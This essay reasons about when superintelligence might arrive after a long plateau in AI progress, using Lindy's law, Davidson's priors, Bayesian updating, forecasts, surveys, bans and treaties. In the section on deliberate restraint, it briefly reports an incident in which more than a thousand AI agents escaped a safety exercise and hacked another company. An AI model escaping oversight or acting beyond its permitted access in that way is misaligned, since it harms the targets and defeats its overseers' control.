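A long plateau is evidence about the date only because nobody knows the yearly chance of finding a new method. If we knew it was exactly 1 percent, it would still be 1 percent after twenty years without one, just as a fair die that has missed six twenty times is no less likely to land on it next time. Searching for a new method is more like throwing a die that might be loaded. Each year without success is a small reason to lower the estimate, and how far a forecaster should lower it depends on what they believed beforehand.

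### Lindy's law

Lindy's law, by which the wait ahead is likely to be about as long as the wait so far, has a simple formula. If people have waited T years for an event, the chance that they will wait at least t more is

T ÷ (T + t).

After ten years without the event, there is a 50 percent chance of waiting at least another ten (10 ÷ 20) and a 25 percent chance of waiting at least another thirty (10 ÷ 40). After T years, the event has a 25 percent chance of happening within the next T/3 years, a 50 percent chance within the next T years and a 75 percent chance within the next 3T years.

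On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the idea with geysers. If a visitor reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because arriving in the last hour of such a long wait would take extraordinary luck. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86 percent chance of another in the next hour.

He also uses the law to argue that a new paradigm may not be far away. On Astral Codex Ten, he calculates that because the transformer was nine years old in 2026, an advance of the same importance has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a one-in-four chance of arriving within three. An advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has an even chance of arriving within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within five. He concludes that even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm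 should expect a 25 percent chance that it will be invented within three to five years. These estimates are for the arrival of a new method, which might lead to ASI or only to another plateau.

After a twenty-year plateau, the same reasoning gives much later dates, and they depend heavily on where the count begins.

| Counting from | Years waited by the end of 2046 | One-in-four chance by | Even chance by | Three-in-four chance by |
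|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the stall, 2026 | 20 | 2053 | 2066 | 2106 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 29 | 2056 | 2075 | 2133 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 36 | 2058 | 2082 | 2154 |
| The Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI research, 1956 | 90 | 2076 | 2136 | 2316 |

Counting from the transformer, the date by which superintelligence has an even chance of arriving was 2035 before the plateau and is 2075 after it. The twenty-year plateau moved the date back forty years because each year without superintelligence adds one year to the wait so far and another to the estimated wait ahead.

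The law does not specify where to start counting. Counting from the stall gives an odd result at first, because one month in, the law predicts an even chance of recovery within another month. Counting from 1956 treats the year the transformer was invented like any other year without success. Alexander uses the law to estimate how long the present boom will last, and counts from 2019, when he says the "scaling era" began. That gives the boom an even chance of lasting seven more years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

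The philosopher Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the law has two incompatible versions. Alexander uses the one in which the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. In the version that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot stated in 1982, the average remaining wait equals the wait so far, and the chance of waiting at least t more years is the square of the fraction above. The median remaining wait is then 0.41T, so a successor to the transformer would have an even chance of arriving within four years instead of nine or, after the plateau, within 12 instead of 29. In the median version, a few waits are so long that the average is infinite, so a forecaster who uses it can't give an average date.

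### Objections to Lindy's law

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to Alexander's dates. One complained that he was doing statistics with a single data point, and that this was barely better than making a number up. Another pointed out that updating a correct forecast with the law can make it wrong. If the next paradigm arrives in 2035, the law's median forecast today, a forecaster using the law in 2034 will expect it in 2051.

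A third reader answered with an example from video games. A player keeps defeating the same enemy, hoping it will drop a rare item, without knowing how often it does. The longer the player goes without the item, the rarer it probably is, so the estimate of the remaining wait should grow. The reader who had complained about the changing forecasts accepted this for cases of complete ignorance, but replied that the gaps between past AI advances are known and have been shrinking.

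On Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the first networks with several layers from modern deep learning. The next three gaps are seven, five and two years. But people remember the recent past in more detail, so someone making the same list in 2060 might leave out chatbots and reasoning models. A plateau would also break the pattern of shrinking gaps, because twenty years without a landmark would be longer than any gap since 2010. It would still be less than half as long as the 43-year gap.

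Lindy's law also gives the wrong answer when people can see an event approaching. A reader gave the example of a bus that comes about every twenty minutes, so after a seventeen-minute wait it is probably close. Some routes to ASI are a little like this. The cost of mapping a neuron's connections has fallen steeply, and if it kept falling during a plateau, brain emulation would be getting closer. If a route depends on an idea that nobody has had, there would be no such sign that it was close.

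Alexander expects progress to be faster than the law predicts, because the number of AI researchers keeps growing and AI will help them, so he treats the law's dates as a useful upper bound. That is reasonable in a boom but much less so after a stall, when laboratories would probably be shrinking.

### Counting failed attempts since 1956

Lindy's law is based only on how long people have waited, but people also know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed quickly. Davidson worked out a way to include this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. This is a stricter standard than matching a typical person.

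Davidson treats each year since the Dartmouth conference as an attempt that has the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance after n failed years at 1 ÷ (n + 2). The problem is what this implies about 1956. The researchers at Dartmouth should have seen a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson instead lets the forecaster choose a first-year chance, f. After n failed years, the yearly chance is

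1 ÷ (n + 1/f).

If f is 1/300, the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 600 after 300 years of failure. The formula works like Lindy's law with about 1/f imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. The imaginary years represent the forecaster's initial doubt.

Davidson chose f by looking at groups of comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and thought anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

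A twenty-year plateau would only slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI, because the estimate already accounts for 70 failed years up to 2026. If f, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/300, the yearly chance falls from 1 in 370 after 70 failed years to 1 in 390 after 90. If f is 1/100, it falls from 1 in 170 to 1 in 190. The chance of AGI in the twenty years after the plateau would be about 5 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Davidson made a similar point in 2021, when he wrote that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. In his model, anyone who put that chance below about 5 percent must have believed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

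Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the forecaster must also choose how firmly to hold the initial estimate. This choice affects how much a plateau lowers it. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and holds that estimate as loosely as Davidson recommends will be at 1 in 200 after 100 failures, while someone who holds it ten times as firmly will be at 1 in 110.

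A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's article called the approach useless because there was no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. The objection is fair against any precise value of f, but the model's conclusions hold under some changes to its structure. Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success then starts near zero, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, this version's estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps remain must allow that there may be only one.

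The model's more serious weakness is that it leaves out how good AI is. Davidson thought this made its near-term predictions too high, since the AI of 2021 fell so far short of AGI. In 2026 the same omission makes them too low, because AI does expert-level work wherever answers are easy to check. A stall would not erase those abilities, so 5 percent is a poor estimate of the chance of AGI after a plateau. The model is more useful for showing how little a plateau should change an opinion already based on the whole history of the field.

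### Counting research instead of years

A year of searching by ten thousand people is a better test of whether a new method is within reach than a year of searching by a hundred. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of an attempt, a 1 percent increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years, and a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest system so far. He chose percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take, so going from 100 units to 200 seems about as likely to be enough as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

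In "Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he measured attempts to build it in years, 8 percent when he measured them by research and 15 percent by computing power. Research and computing power were both growing quickly, so each year counted as many attempts under those two measures.

In a plateau this works in reverse. Suppose the number of researchers had been doubling every year, so that all past research added up to two years of work by the present staff. If the number then stayed level for twenty years, the total would grow to 22 years of work. That is an elevenfold increase, or about 240 successive steps of 1 percent. During the boom, the total doubled every year, which is about 70 steps a year. By this count, a twenty-year plateau contains only as many attempts as three and a half boom years.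 If nine-tenths of the researchers left at the start, it would contain only as many as one boom year.

A forecaster who counts research attempts rather than years should treat a plateau with little research as weak evidence that the breakthrough is hard. That forecaster also has less reason to expect it soon, because each further year of the plateau would bring few new attempts.

Counting computing power leads to a stranger result, because Davidson's count goes up only when someone trains a system with more computing power than anyone has used before. If laboratories stopped setting records, there would be no new attempts to count. The chance of AGI in his model would then be zero for as long as that lasted, and those years would be no evidence either way. This is hard to believe, because a better method might need less computing power than LLMs do. Davidson chose this definition to explore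 the idea that ever-larger training runs drive progress, and a stall of LLMs would be a strong reason to doubt that idea.

### A mixture of easy and hard worlds

To see the effect of waiting, suppose a forecaster starts the plateau with three possibilities in mind. Their weights are invented for the example.

- There is a 50 percent chance that the successor is within easy reach, perhaps because one of the existing rivals to LLMs only needs a proper test. A breakthrough then has a 10 percent chance of coming each year.
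- There is a 30 percent chance that it needs an idea nobody has had, and the yearly chance is 1 percent.
- There is a 20 percent chance that some deep obstacle blocks every approach people can think of, and the yearly chance is 0.1 percent.

The overall yearly chance at the start is 5.3 percent (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1). Twenty years then pass without a breakthrough, and the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule:

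1. Work out how likely twenty empty years are in each case. The answers are 12 percent for the easy case (0.9²⁰), 82 percent for the middle one (0.99²⁰) and 98 percent for the hard one (0.999²⁰).
2. Multiply each by its starting weight. This gives 6.1, 24.5 and 19.6 percent, which add up to 50.2.
3. Divide each by that total. The new weights are 12, 49 and 39 percent.
4. Recalculate the yearly chance with the new weights. It is now 1.7 percent.

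| Empty years so far | Weight on a yearly chance of 10% | Weight on 1% | Weight on 0.1% | Overall yearly chance | Chance of a breakthrough in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 12% | 49% | 39% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 40 | 2% | 50% | 48% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 100 | 0% | 38% | 62% | 0.4% | 8% |

The estimated yearly chance of superintelligence falls mostly in the early part of a plateau, because twenty years without superintelligence are enough to make it unlikely that building it is easy. After that, the forecaster learns slowly from waiting. Yearly chances of 1 percent and 0.1 percent would both usually lead to decades without superintelligence, so even after forty years the forecaster couldn't tell which was right.

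A long plateau lowers the chance that a breakthrough comes soon much more than the chance that one comes eventually. After the twenty-year plateau, the forecaster should put the probability of a breakthrough at 47 percent within the next century and 86 percent within the next thousand years, assuming the search continues for that long.

A more sceptical forecaster might initially give the easy case a 20 percent probability and each of the others 40 percent. Her estimate of the yearly chance would fall from 2.4 percent to 0.8 percent over the same twenty years. She and the first forecaster would still disagree by a factor of about two.

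All three cases assume that a breakthrough will eventually come. Davidson's central estimate gave a starting weight of 10 percent to AGI being impossible. If the first forecaster did the same and scaled down the other weights to make room, that 10 percent would rise to 18 percent after twenty years without a breakthrough, and to only 28 percent after a hundred.

The research done during a plateau would matter more than the plateau's length. If laboratories had trained every known rival to LLMs, each with as much computing power as a leading LLM, and all of them had disappointed, five years could be enough to rule out most versions of the easy case. Even a thirty-year plateau would not rule it out if the money had run out before anyone tried those rivals.

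### Why Lindy's law works, and when it fails

Ord shows that Lindy's law is a mixture of this kind taken to its limit. Suppose that the yearly chance k never changes but could be anything from zero to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. For a given k, the probability of no breakthrough in t years is e^(−kt). Averaged over all the possible values of k, it is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt).

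After a long wait, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1 ÷ (Kt). The chance of waiting at least t more years after T is S(T + t) ÷ S(T), which is therefore about T ÷ (T + t). So the law follows from a steady chance of unknown size and does not require a long record of similar cases. As the years pass, the forecaster's estimate of that chance changes, but the breakthrough gets no harder.

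The derivation also shows that the law holds only if the yearly chance of a breakthrough could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster is certain that the yearly chance is at least 1 percent, their estimate will fall towards 1 percent but never below it, and a breakthrough within the next hundred years will be at least 63 percent likely, however long the plateau has lasted. After a very long plateau, optimists and pessimists would mostly disagree about whether the yearly chance has such a minimum.

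The yearly chance might also rise over time as knowledge builds up. Ord finds that if it rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the tail of late dates is still long, but thinner. After a twenty-year wait, there would be an even chance of arrival within about eight more years, instead of twenty. If the yearly chance rises exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears. Ord suggests that this is why a 90-year-old can't expect to live another 90 years, since the risk of death rises exponentially in old age. The most obvious driver of exponential growth in the chance of a breakthrough is rapidly growing investment in AI, which a stall would probably end.

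Another objection is to the geyser argument's assumption that the visitor arrives at a random moment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* pointed out that people who wonder when AGI will arrive are much more numerous near the end of the wait than at the beginning. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within one doubling time of the end, so anyone asking the question should expect AGI fairly soon. This objection depends on continued growth, but interest would probably fall during a plateau, so a person still asking in 2046 could not assume that she was near the end.

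Ord concludes in *The Lindy Effect* that the law's estimate is a good starting point when little else is known, but that other methods can be more accurate as more information becomes available. The best other information we currently have about the date of ASI is the judgement of people who study AI.

### What forecasters expect

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That is close to ASI. His median date is 2038, and he sees a 10 percent chance that such AI will arrive by about 2029 and a 10 percent chance that it will not have arrived by 2126.

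The yearly chance already falls over time in this forecast. Ord's figures imply an average of about 6 percent a year between 2029 and 2038, and about 2 percent a year between 2038 and 2126. This fall is close to the one in the example above, although he did not build the forecast from a mixture of easy and hard worlds.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is among the best-known people who expect powerful AI soon. He forecasts when AI will match the best human experts on nearly every intellectual task, a bar between AGI and ASI. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27 percent chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord breaks the forecast down by American presidential term, with 28 percent in the current one, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later.

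By these figures, if such AI had still not arrived after ten years, in January 2037, only the last 24 percent of Kokotajlo's forecast would be left. More than 10 of those 24 points lie after 2050, so he should then put the chance that the wait would last beyond 2050 at more than 40 percent. People who now expect such AI soon could become sceptics after a long plateau without abandoning their present views, because the tail of their forecast already contains much of what a sceptic would forecast.

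Most published forecasts have an early peak and a long tail. Ord looked at a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 and found that every one had an 80 percent range at least fifty years wide. He thinks everyone's forecast should be roughly like this, because informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of their equally qualified colleagues are wrong.

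Forecasts of this kind can't be read directly as forecasts for a plateau, because they average over futures in which LLMs lead straight to ASI and futures in which they stall. Much of the probability they give to ASI in the next ten years comes from the first group. A forecaster who became convinced that LLMs had stalled would have to remove that probability at once, without waiting for twenty years to pass without ASI.

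### Surveys of researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers, questioning thousands of people who presented papers at leading AI conferences. Their 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues described as still the latest large one in early 2026, gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2022 survey had given 2060 and 2164. Changes in the wording of the question shifted the answers by ten to fifteen years.

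A median forecast that moves by 13 years in one year is a poor guide to a date two decades away. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT, and researchers evidently revised their forecasts sharply in response. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did the same, shortening their average estimate of the wait for AGI from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period. A stall would probably lengthen forecasts just as quickly, so dates collected during a plateau would partly reflect how discouraged researchers were.

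Another survey, of 475 people, was part of a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. In it, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2035 would have given the same answer as someone who thought it would never happen. The result therefore doesn't show that most experts think AGI is far away or impossible, though sceptics often cite it as if it did.

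The best clues to what such doubters expect instead are their actions and their statements elsewhere. Prominent critics of LLMs, such as Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, are building alternatives, which would make little sense if they thought general intelligence was out of reach. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says opinion in the AI industry ranges from people who think ASI might arrive in 2028 to people who think it is 15, 20 or 25 years away, so even the pessimists in that range expect it within decades.

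The two surveys are also consistent if most researchers expect a different method to succeed within about a generation. This is only an inference, because the surveys had different respondents, took place two years apart, and included no question about the date in the event of a stall.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists four uncertainties that keep late dates plausible. The first two are whether current models lack some crucial ability, such as learning from few examples or having original insights, and whether training on tasks with checkable answers also improves work that nobody can check. A stall well short of ASI would suggest that the models do lack such an ability and that the training doesn't improve uncheckable work. The other two are how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help, and whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would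 hold back AI research even if AI did all of it. A stall would leave those two open, and both affect how quickly a successor to today's approaches could reach ASI once someone found it.

### Breakthroughs that experts misjudged

Experts have badly misjudged how close a breakthrough was, in both directions. In October 2025 the programmer and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said it would take about a decade to make them work. Two months later he tried the newest coding agents and described them as a powerful "alien tool" that was shaking his profession. Wiblin, who was also surprised, notes that researchers had made no visible progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. More training had made each step reliable enough for agents to finish long tasks.

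Karpathy, who had worked on the technology for years, was right that the agents of October 2025 were unreliable, but he wrongly assumed that fixing them would require something new. People living through a plateau could make the same mistake, because a method that is slightly too unreliable to use looks much like one that will never work.

Nuclear fusion is the standard example of a breakthrough that experts thought was much closer than it was. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to release controlled fusion energy within two decades. Physicists knew fusion was possible because it powers the Sun, and the United States had already tested a hydrogen bomb. Governments funded the research throughout. But no laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than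 its lasers had delivered to the fuel until one in California did in December 2022, and no power station runs on fusion today. The brain likewise shows that general intelligence is possible, but physicists who had such a proof for fusion, and understood the theory well, were still wrong about the date by more than forty years.

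## What could keep superintelligence from ever being built?

Even if ASI is possible and people could find a way to build it, someone still has to do the building. AI Impacts thinks somebody probably would, because of the money. The last part of its argument runs as follows:

1. "Superhuman AI" could do most human work better or more cheaply than people. Unless the best feasible AI were only slightly better than people, its economic value would be at least on the scale of the global labour market.
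2. Its creators would probably keep a substantial part of that value, as makers of commercial software do, so they would have a large incentive to create it.
3. If people can build a type of machine and have a strong incentive to do so, they probably will.

AI Impacts calls the second step relatively uncertain. A machine can be very valuable to the world without being profitable for its maker, and social or legal penalties could cancel any profit. Competition could also reduce the profit, because free AI models tend to catch up with commercial ones.

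The reward also comes only from the finished machine, while an investor during a plateau has to pay for a search that may fail. Long odds alone need not put investors off. If ASI would earn its owner $5 trillion, a project with one chance in a thousand of finding it is worth $5 billion on average. Delay is a bigger problem. To an investor who wants 8 percent a year, $5 trillion in forty years is worth about $230 billion today, so the same project is worth only $230 million. Governments and universities can wait longer, but they choose what to fund for reasons other than profit.

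### Chalmers's defeaters and Prinz's doubts

Chalmers divides the "defeaters" that could prevent superintelligence into situational ones (disasters and resource shortages) and motivational ones (lack of interest and active prevention). He thinks the motivational ones are more likely, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

A critic writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, complained that the condition "absent defeaters" in Chalmers's argument covers anything that might get in the way. Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have. His argument would therefore be wrong if nobody could ever find a method for building superintelligence.

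The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought that defeaters were very likely. Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's reasoning proves both too much and too little. His main argument builds on Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a computer simulation:

1. If superintelligence is likely to arise, it has probably arisen somewhere already.
2. Superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, so most beings like us would be simulated, and we probably are too.
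3. Our creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.
4. So a catastrophe will probably stop us first.

Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, the way a scientist leaves a program running overnight and collects the statistics in the morning. The simulators could take precautions against anything leaking out, and would have little reason to fear what happened inside. That reply weakens the third step, which also rests on a guess about the simulators' motives.

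Prinz also suggested that we might destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if no such disaster happens. That is a fair defence of his argument, but it leaves open whether ASI will actually arrive.

### Extinction and collapse

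Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) deals with threats that could end humanity or destroy its potential. Extinction would rule out ASI unless some other species or machine took over the work. A collapse that people survived would have to be permanent to do the same. Chalmers says a nuclear war, for example, might set back our technology enormously, but such a setback would only delay ASI.

If a war killed half of humanity, about four billion people would remain, as many as in the mid-1970s, when AI research was already almost twenty years old. They would have lost a great deal, perhaps including the few factories that can make advanced chips, and rebuilding might take generations. But they would have books and old computers, and would know what was possible. The best reason to fear they might never recover is that earlier generations have already burned much of the easily reached coal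 and oil, so a second industrial revolution would have to happen without it.

AI would still be dangerous if progress stalled. Chalmers allowed that artificial systems might cause the disaster that ends progress, and such a disaster would not require superintelligence. The American politicians behind a bill to ban ASI say AI models have already created viruses never seen before. A model that had stopped improving could still help someone turn such a virus into a weapon.

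### Fewer people to do the research

Research could also fade away without any disaster if the population kept shrinking. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s and then fall, and birth rates have often dropped faster than it forecast. A population stays level if women have about 2.1 children each. If they had 1.6, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, a decline of nearly 1 percent a year.

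If the number of AI researchers shrank by 1 percent a year forever, all their future work would add up to only 100 years of work by the original staff (1 ÷ 0.01). Suppose all earlier research came to two years of work by the same staff, as it would after a boom in which the workforce doubled every year. Total research could then grow at most 51-fold, which is about 400 successive increases of 1 percent. The boom would have produced about 70 such increases a year. If each increase counts as one attempt at a breakthrough, the endless decline would allow fewer attempts than six years of the boom. If the number of researchers stayed constant instead, the number of attempts would have no limit, though they would come less and less often.

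A shrinking population could prevent superintelligence by reducing the number of researchers, and a shrinking economy could do so by cutting research budgets, but either decline would have to last a very long time. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, more than a third of the researchers would be left after a century. After five centuries, a world of ten billion people would have shrunk to about 66 million, but few trends in human behaviour have lasted that long. Only a tiny fraction of people work on AI now, so that share could rise as the population fell, and existing AI could take over some of the work. Population decline is therefore a serious obstacle only if the idea missing from today's approaches takes centuries to find.

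### AI that is good enough for its customers

The "superhuman AI" in AI Impacts' argument is a lower bar than ASI, and someone would have to want the further improvement enough to fund it. Some tasks, such as recording a phone number, gain nothing from more intelligence once they are done correctly. If a stalled AI did most paid work well enough, its customers might want it cheaper rather than more intelligent, and funding for further progress might dry up, much as it did for record-breaking jets after 1976.

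However, some customers, such as trading firms, armies and drug companies, would keep paying for better AI because they want to outdo their rivals, whatever level the rivals have reached. The remaining market would also be large. If stalled AI did 80 percent of the remote work that Ege Erdil valued at $20 trillion a year, the other $4 trillion would still be about forty times what the leading AI companies now earn. For the remaining market to be too small to pursue, the stalled AI would have to do nearly everything, and it would then be close to AGI. Enough copies of an AGI could pass the DeepMind test, and cheap computing power might make it possible to run that many. Satisfied customers could therefore end the search permanently only if AI stalled when it could do almost all paid work but could not work well in large numbers.

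### Where deliberate restraint stands

Chalmers once discussed with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the government might try to prevent human-level AI. They agreed it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Chalmers thought legal, financial or military efforts at prevention were entirely possible but might not succeed indefinitely.

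On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress, which would permanently ban developing or deploying ASI. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* gives the sponsors' definition of ASI as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary from Sanders's office, also covered systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. Both definitions are much easier to meet than the DeepMind test, so the ban would apply from around the level of AGI.

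The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent ASI development worldwide. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The public may be more receptive. *Bernie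 Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

AI companies have proposed milder measures, which would slow the approach to ASI without ruling it out. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also said Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

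If today's approaches stalled, the effectiveness of such limits would depend heavily on how capability was measured. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity would also be a poor measure if LLMs stalled, because a successor that learned from video or by trial and error might be bad at predicting text but very capable at everything else.

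The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which humans would always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Keeping control of AI is a different aim from never building ASI, so a government that believed it could control an ASI might sign the compact and continue trying to build one.

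A stall would weaken the fear behind all these proposals. In his announcement, Sanders referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Incidents like that could continue after a stall, but superintelligence would seem remote, and voters would have more pressing worries. But fewer companies would have a financial reason to oppose a ban. A ban passed before the stall might survive for decades, until a promising new method gave someone a reason to repeal it.

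### Toby Ord's case for a treaty

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks both a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible. He argues that people doubt this because they assume the danger will always look as abstract as it does now. If AI improves gradually, he argues, leaders will be able to see from existing systems what the next ones could do, and will act to protect themselves. He also thinks racing to build superintelligence first is a poor strategy, because if one country came close to a technology that could neutralise the other's nuclear weapons, the other would have a strong incentive to strike before it was finished.

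The main obstacle to an agreement not to build superintelligence is checking that both sides comply. Ord thinks many people call this impossible after less than a day's thought, and he cites a Cold War example. The United States and the Soviet Union sawed nuclear-capable bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for each other's spy planes to photograph. Two countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way, inspect each other's data centres, or restrict the handful of companies that make chip-making machines.

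Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes by default when a pause ends, while a moratorium lasts until society decides to lift it. He admits that a moratorium could backfire if computing power accumulated while it was in force and many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. But it could also become normal, discourage speculative investment and get easier to maintain.

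His argument from visible danger depends on AI continuing to improve. In a long plateau, leaders would see nothing new to frighten them, so a treaty might have to wait until a new method was already working. There might then be little time to negotiate it, especially if the method could run on existing chips.

### Technologies that people have given up

Ord's favourite precedent is human reproductive cloning. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Many countries forbid it, but Ord thinks the explanation is that most scientists don't want to do it, rather than policing. A century ago many intellectuals assumed that people would breed better humans once they knew how, and that prediction failed for much the same reason.

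ASI differs from cloning in several ways that matter to whether restraint would last.

| Technology | How well restraint has held | Cost of breaking it | Ease of hiding it | Reward for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | No confirmed birth | Low | Fairly easy | Small |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret programme | Moderate | Easy | Military, though the weapons are hard to control |
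| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them | High | Hard | Security and influence |
| ASI | Untested | Very high now, and falling | Hard for data centres, easy for ideas | Possibly a large share of the world economy, and military dominance |

The high cost of building advanced AI currently makes it easier to restrict. A fertility clinic could attempt human cloning, while a leading AI model needs a data centre that shows up in satellite pictures. But this cost is falling. If better chips and algorithms together got 2.25 times as much out of each dollar every year, a project that costs $50 billion today would cost about $15 million after ten years. A treaty that limited only the size of computing projects would have to keep lowering its limit, or also slow progress in chips and algorithms. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no physical law would stop the cost from becoming very small.

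The most obvious difference between human cloning and ASI is the reward. A cloned child would bring its makers some fame and probably a prison sentence, and would give no country an advantage. ASI might bring its makers a fortune or a decisive weapon. A single violation could also be enough to defeat a ban on ASI, because the system could be copied. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court later jailed him for three years. The norm against editing embryos survived because a few children did not change what everyone else could do.

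People will weigh these precedents differently. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AGI would transform society are best understood as disagreements about the history of technological change, more than about the technology. Someone who thinks that profitable inventions always get built will regard cloning as an exception because there was little money in it, while Ord thinks it shows that people can decide not to want something.

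### Discovery against a permanent stop

Even a very small steady chance of discovery adds up over time, but the chance of a permanent stop competes with it every year. If discovery has a yearly chance d and a permanent stop has a yearly chance s, and both stay the same, the chance that discovery comes first is

d ÷ (d + s).

If every year there is a 1 percent chance that ASI is built and a 1 percent chance that something permanently prevents it, the chance that ASI ever arrives is 50 percent, and allowing more time does not raise it. That eventual chance depends on the ratio of the two yearly chances, while their size affects how long it takes for one of the two events to happen.

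| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Chance that ASI arrives within 100 years | Chance that it ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 9% |

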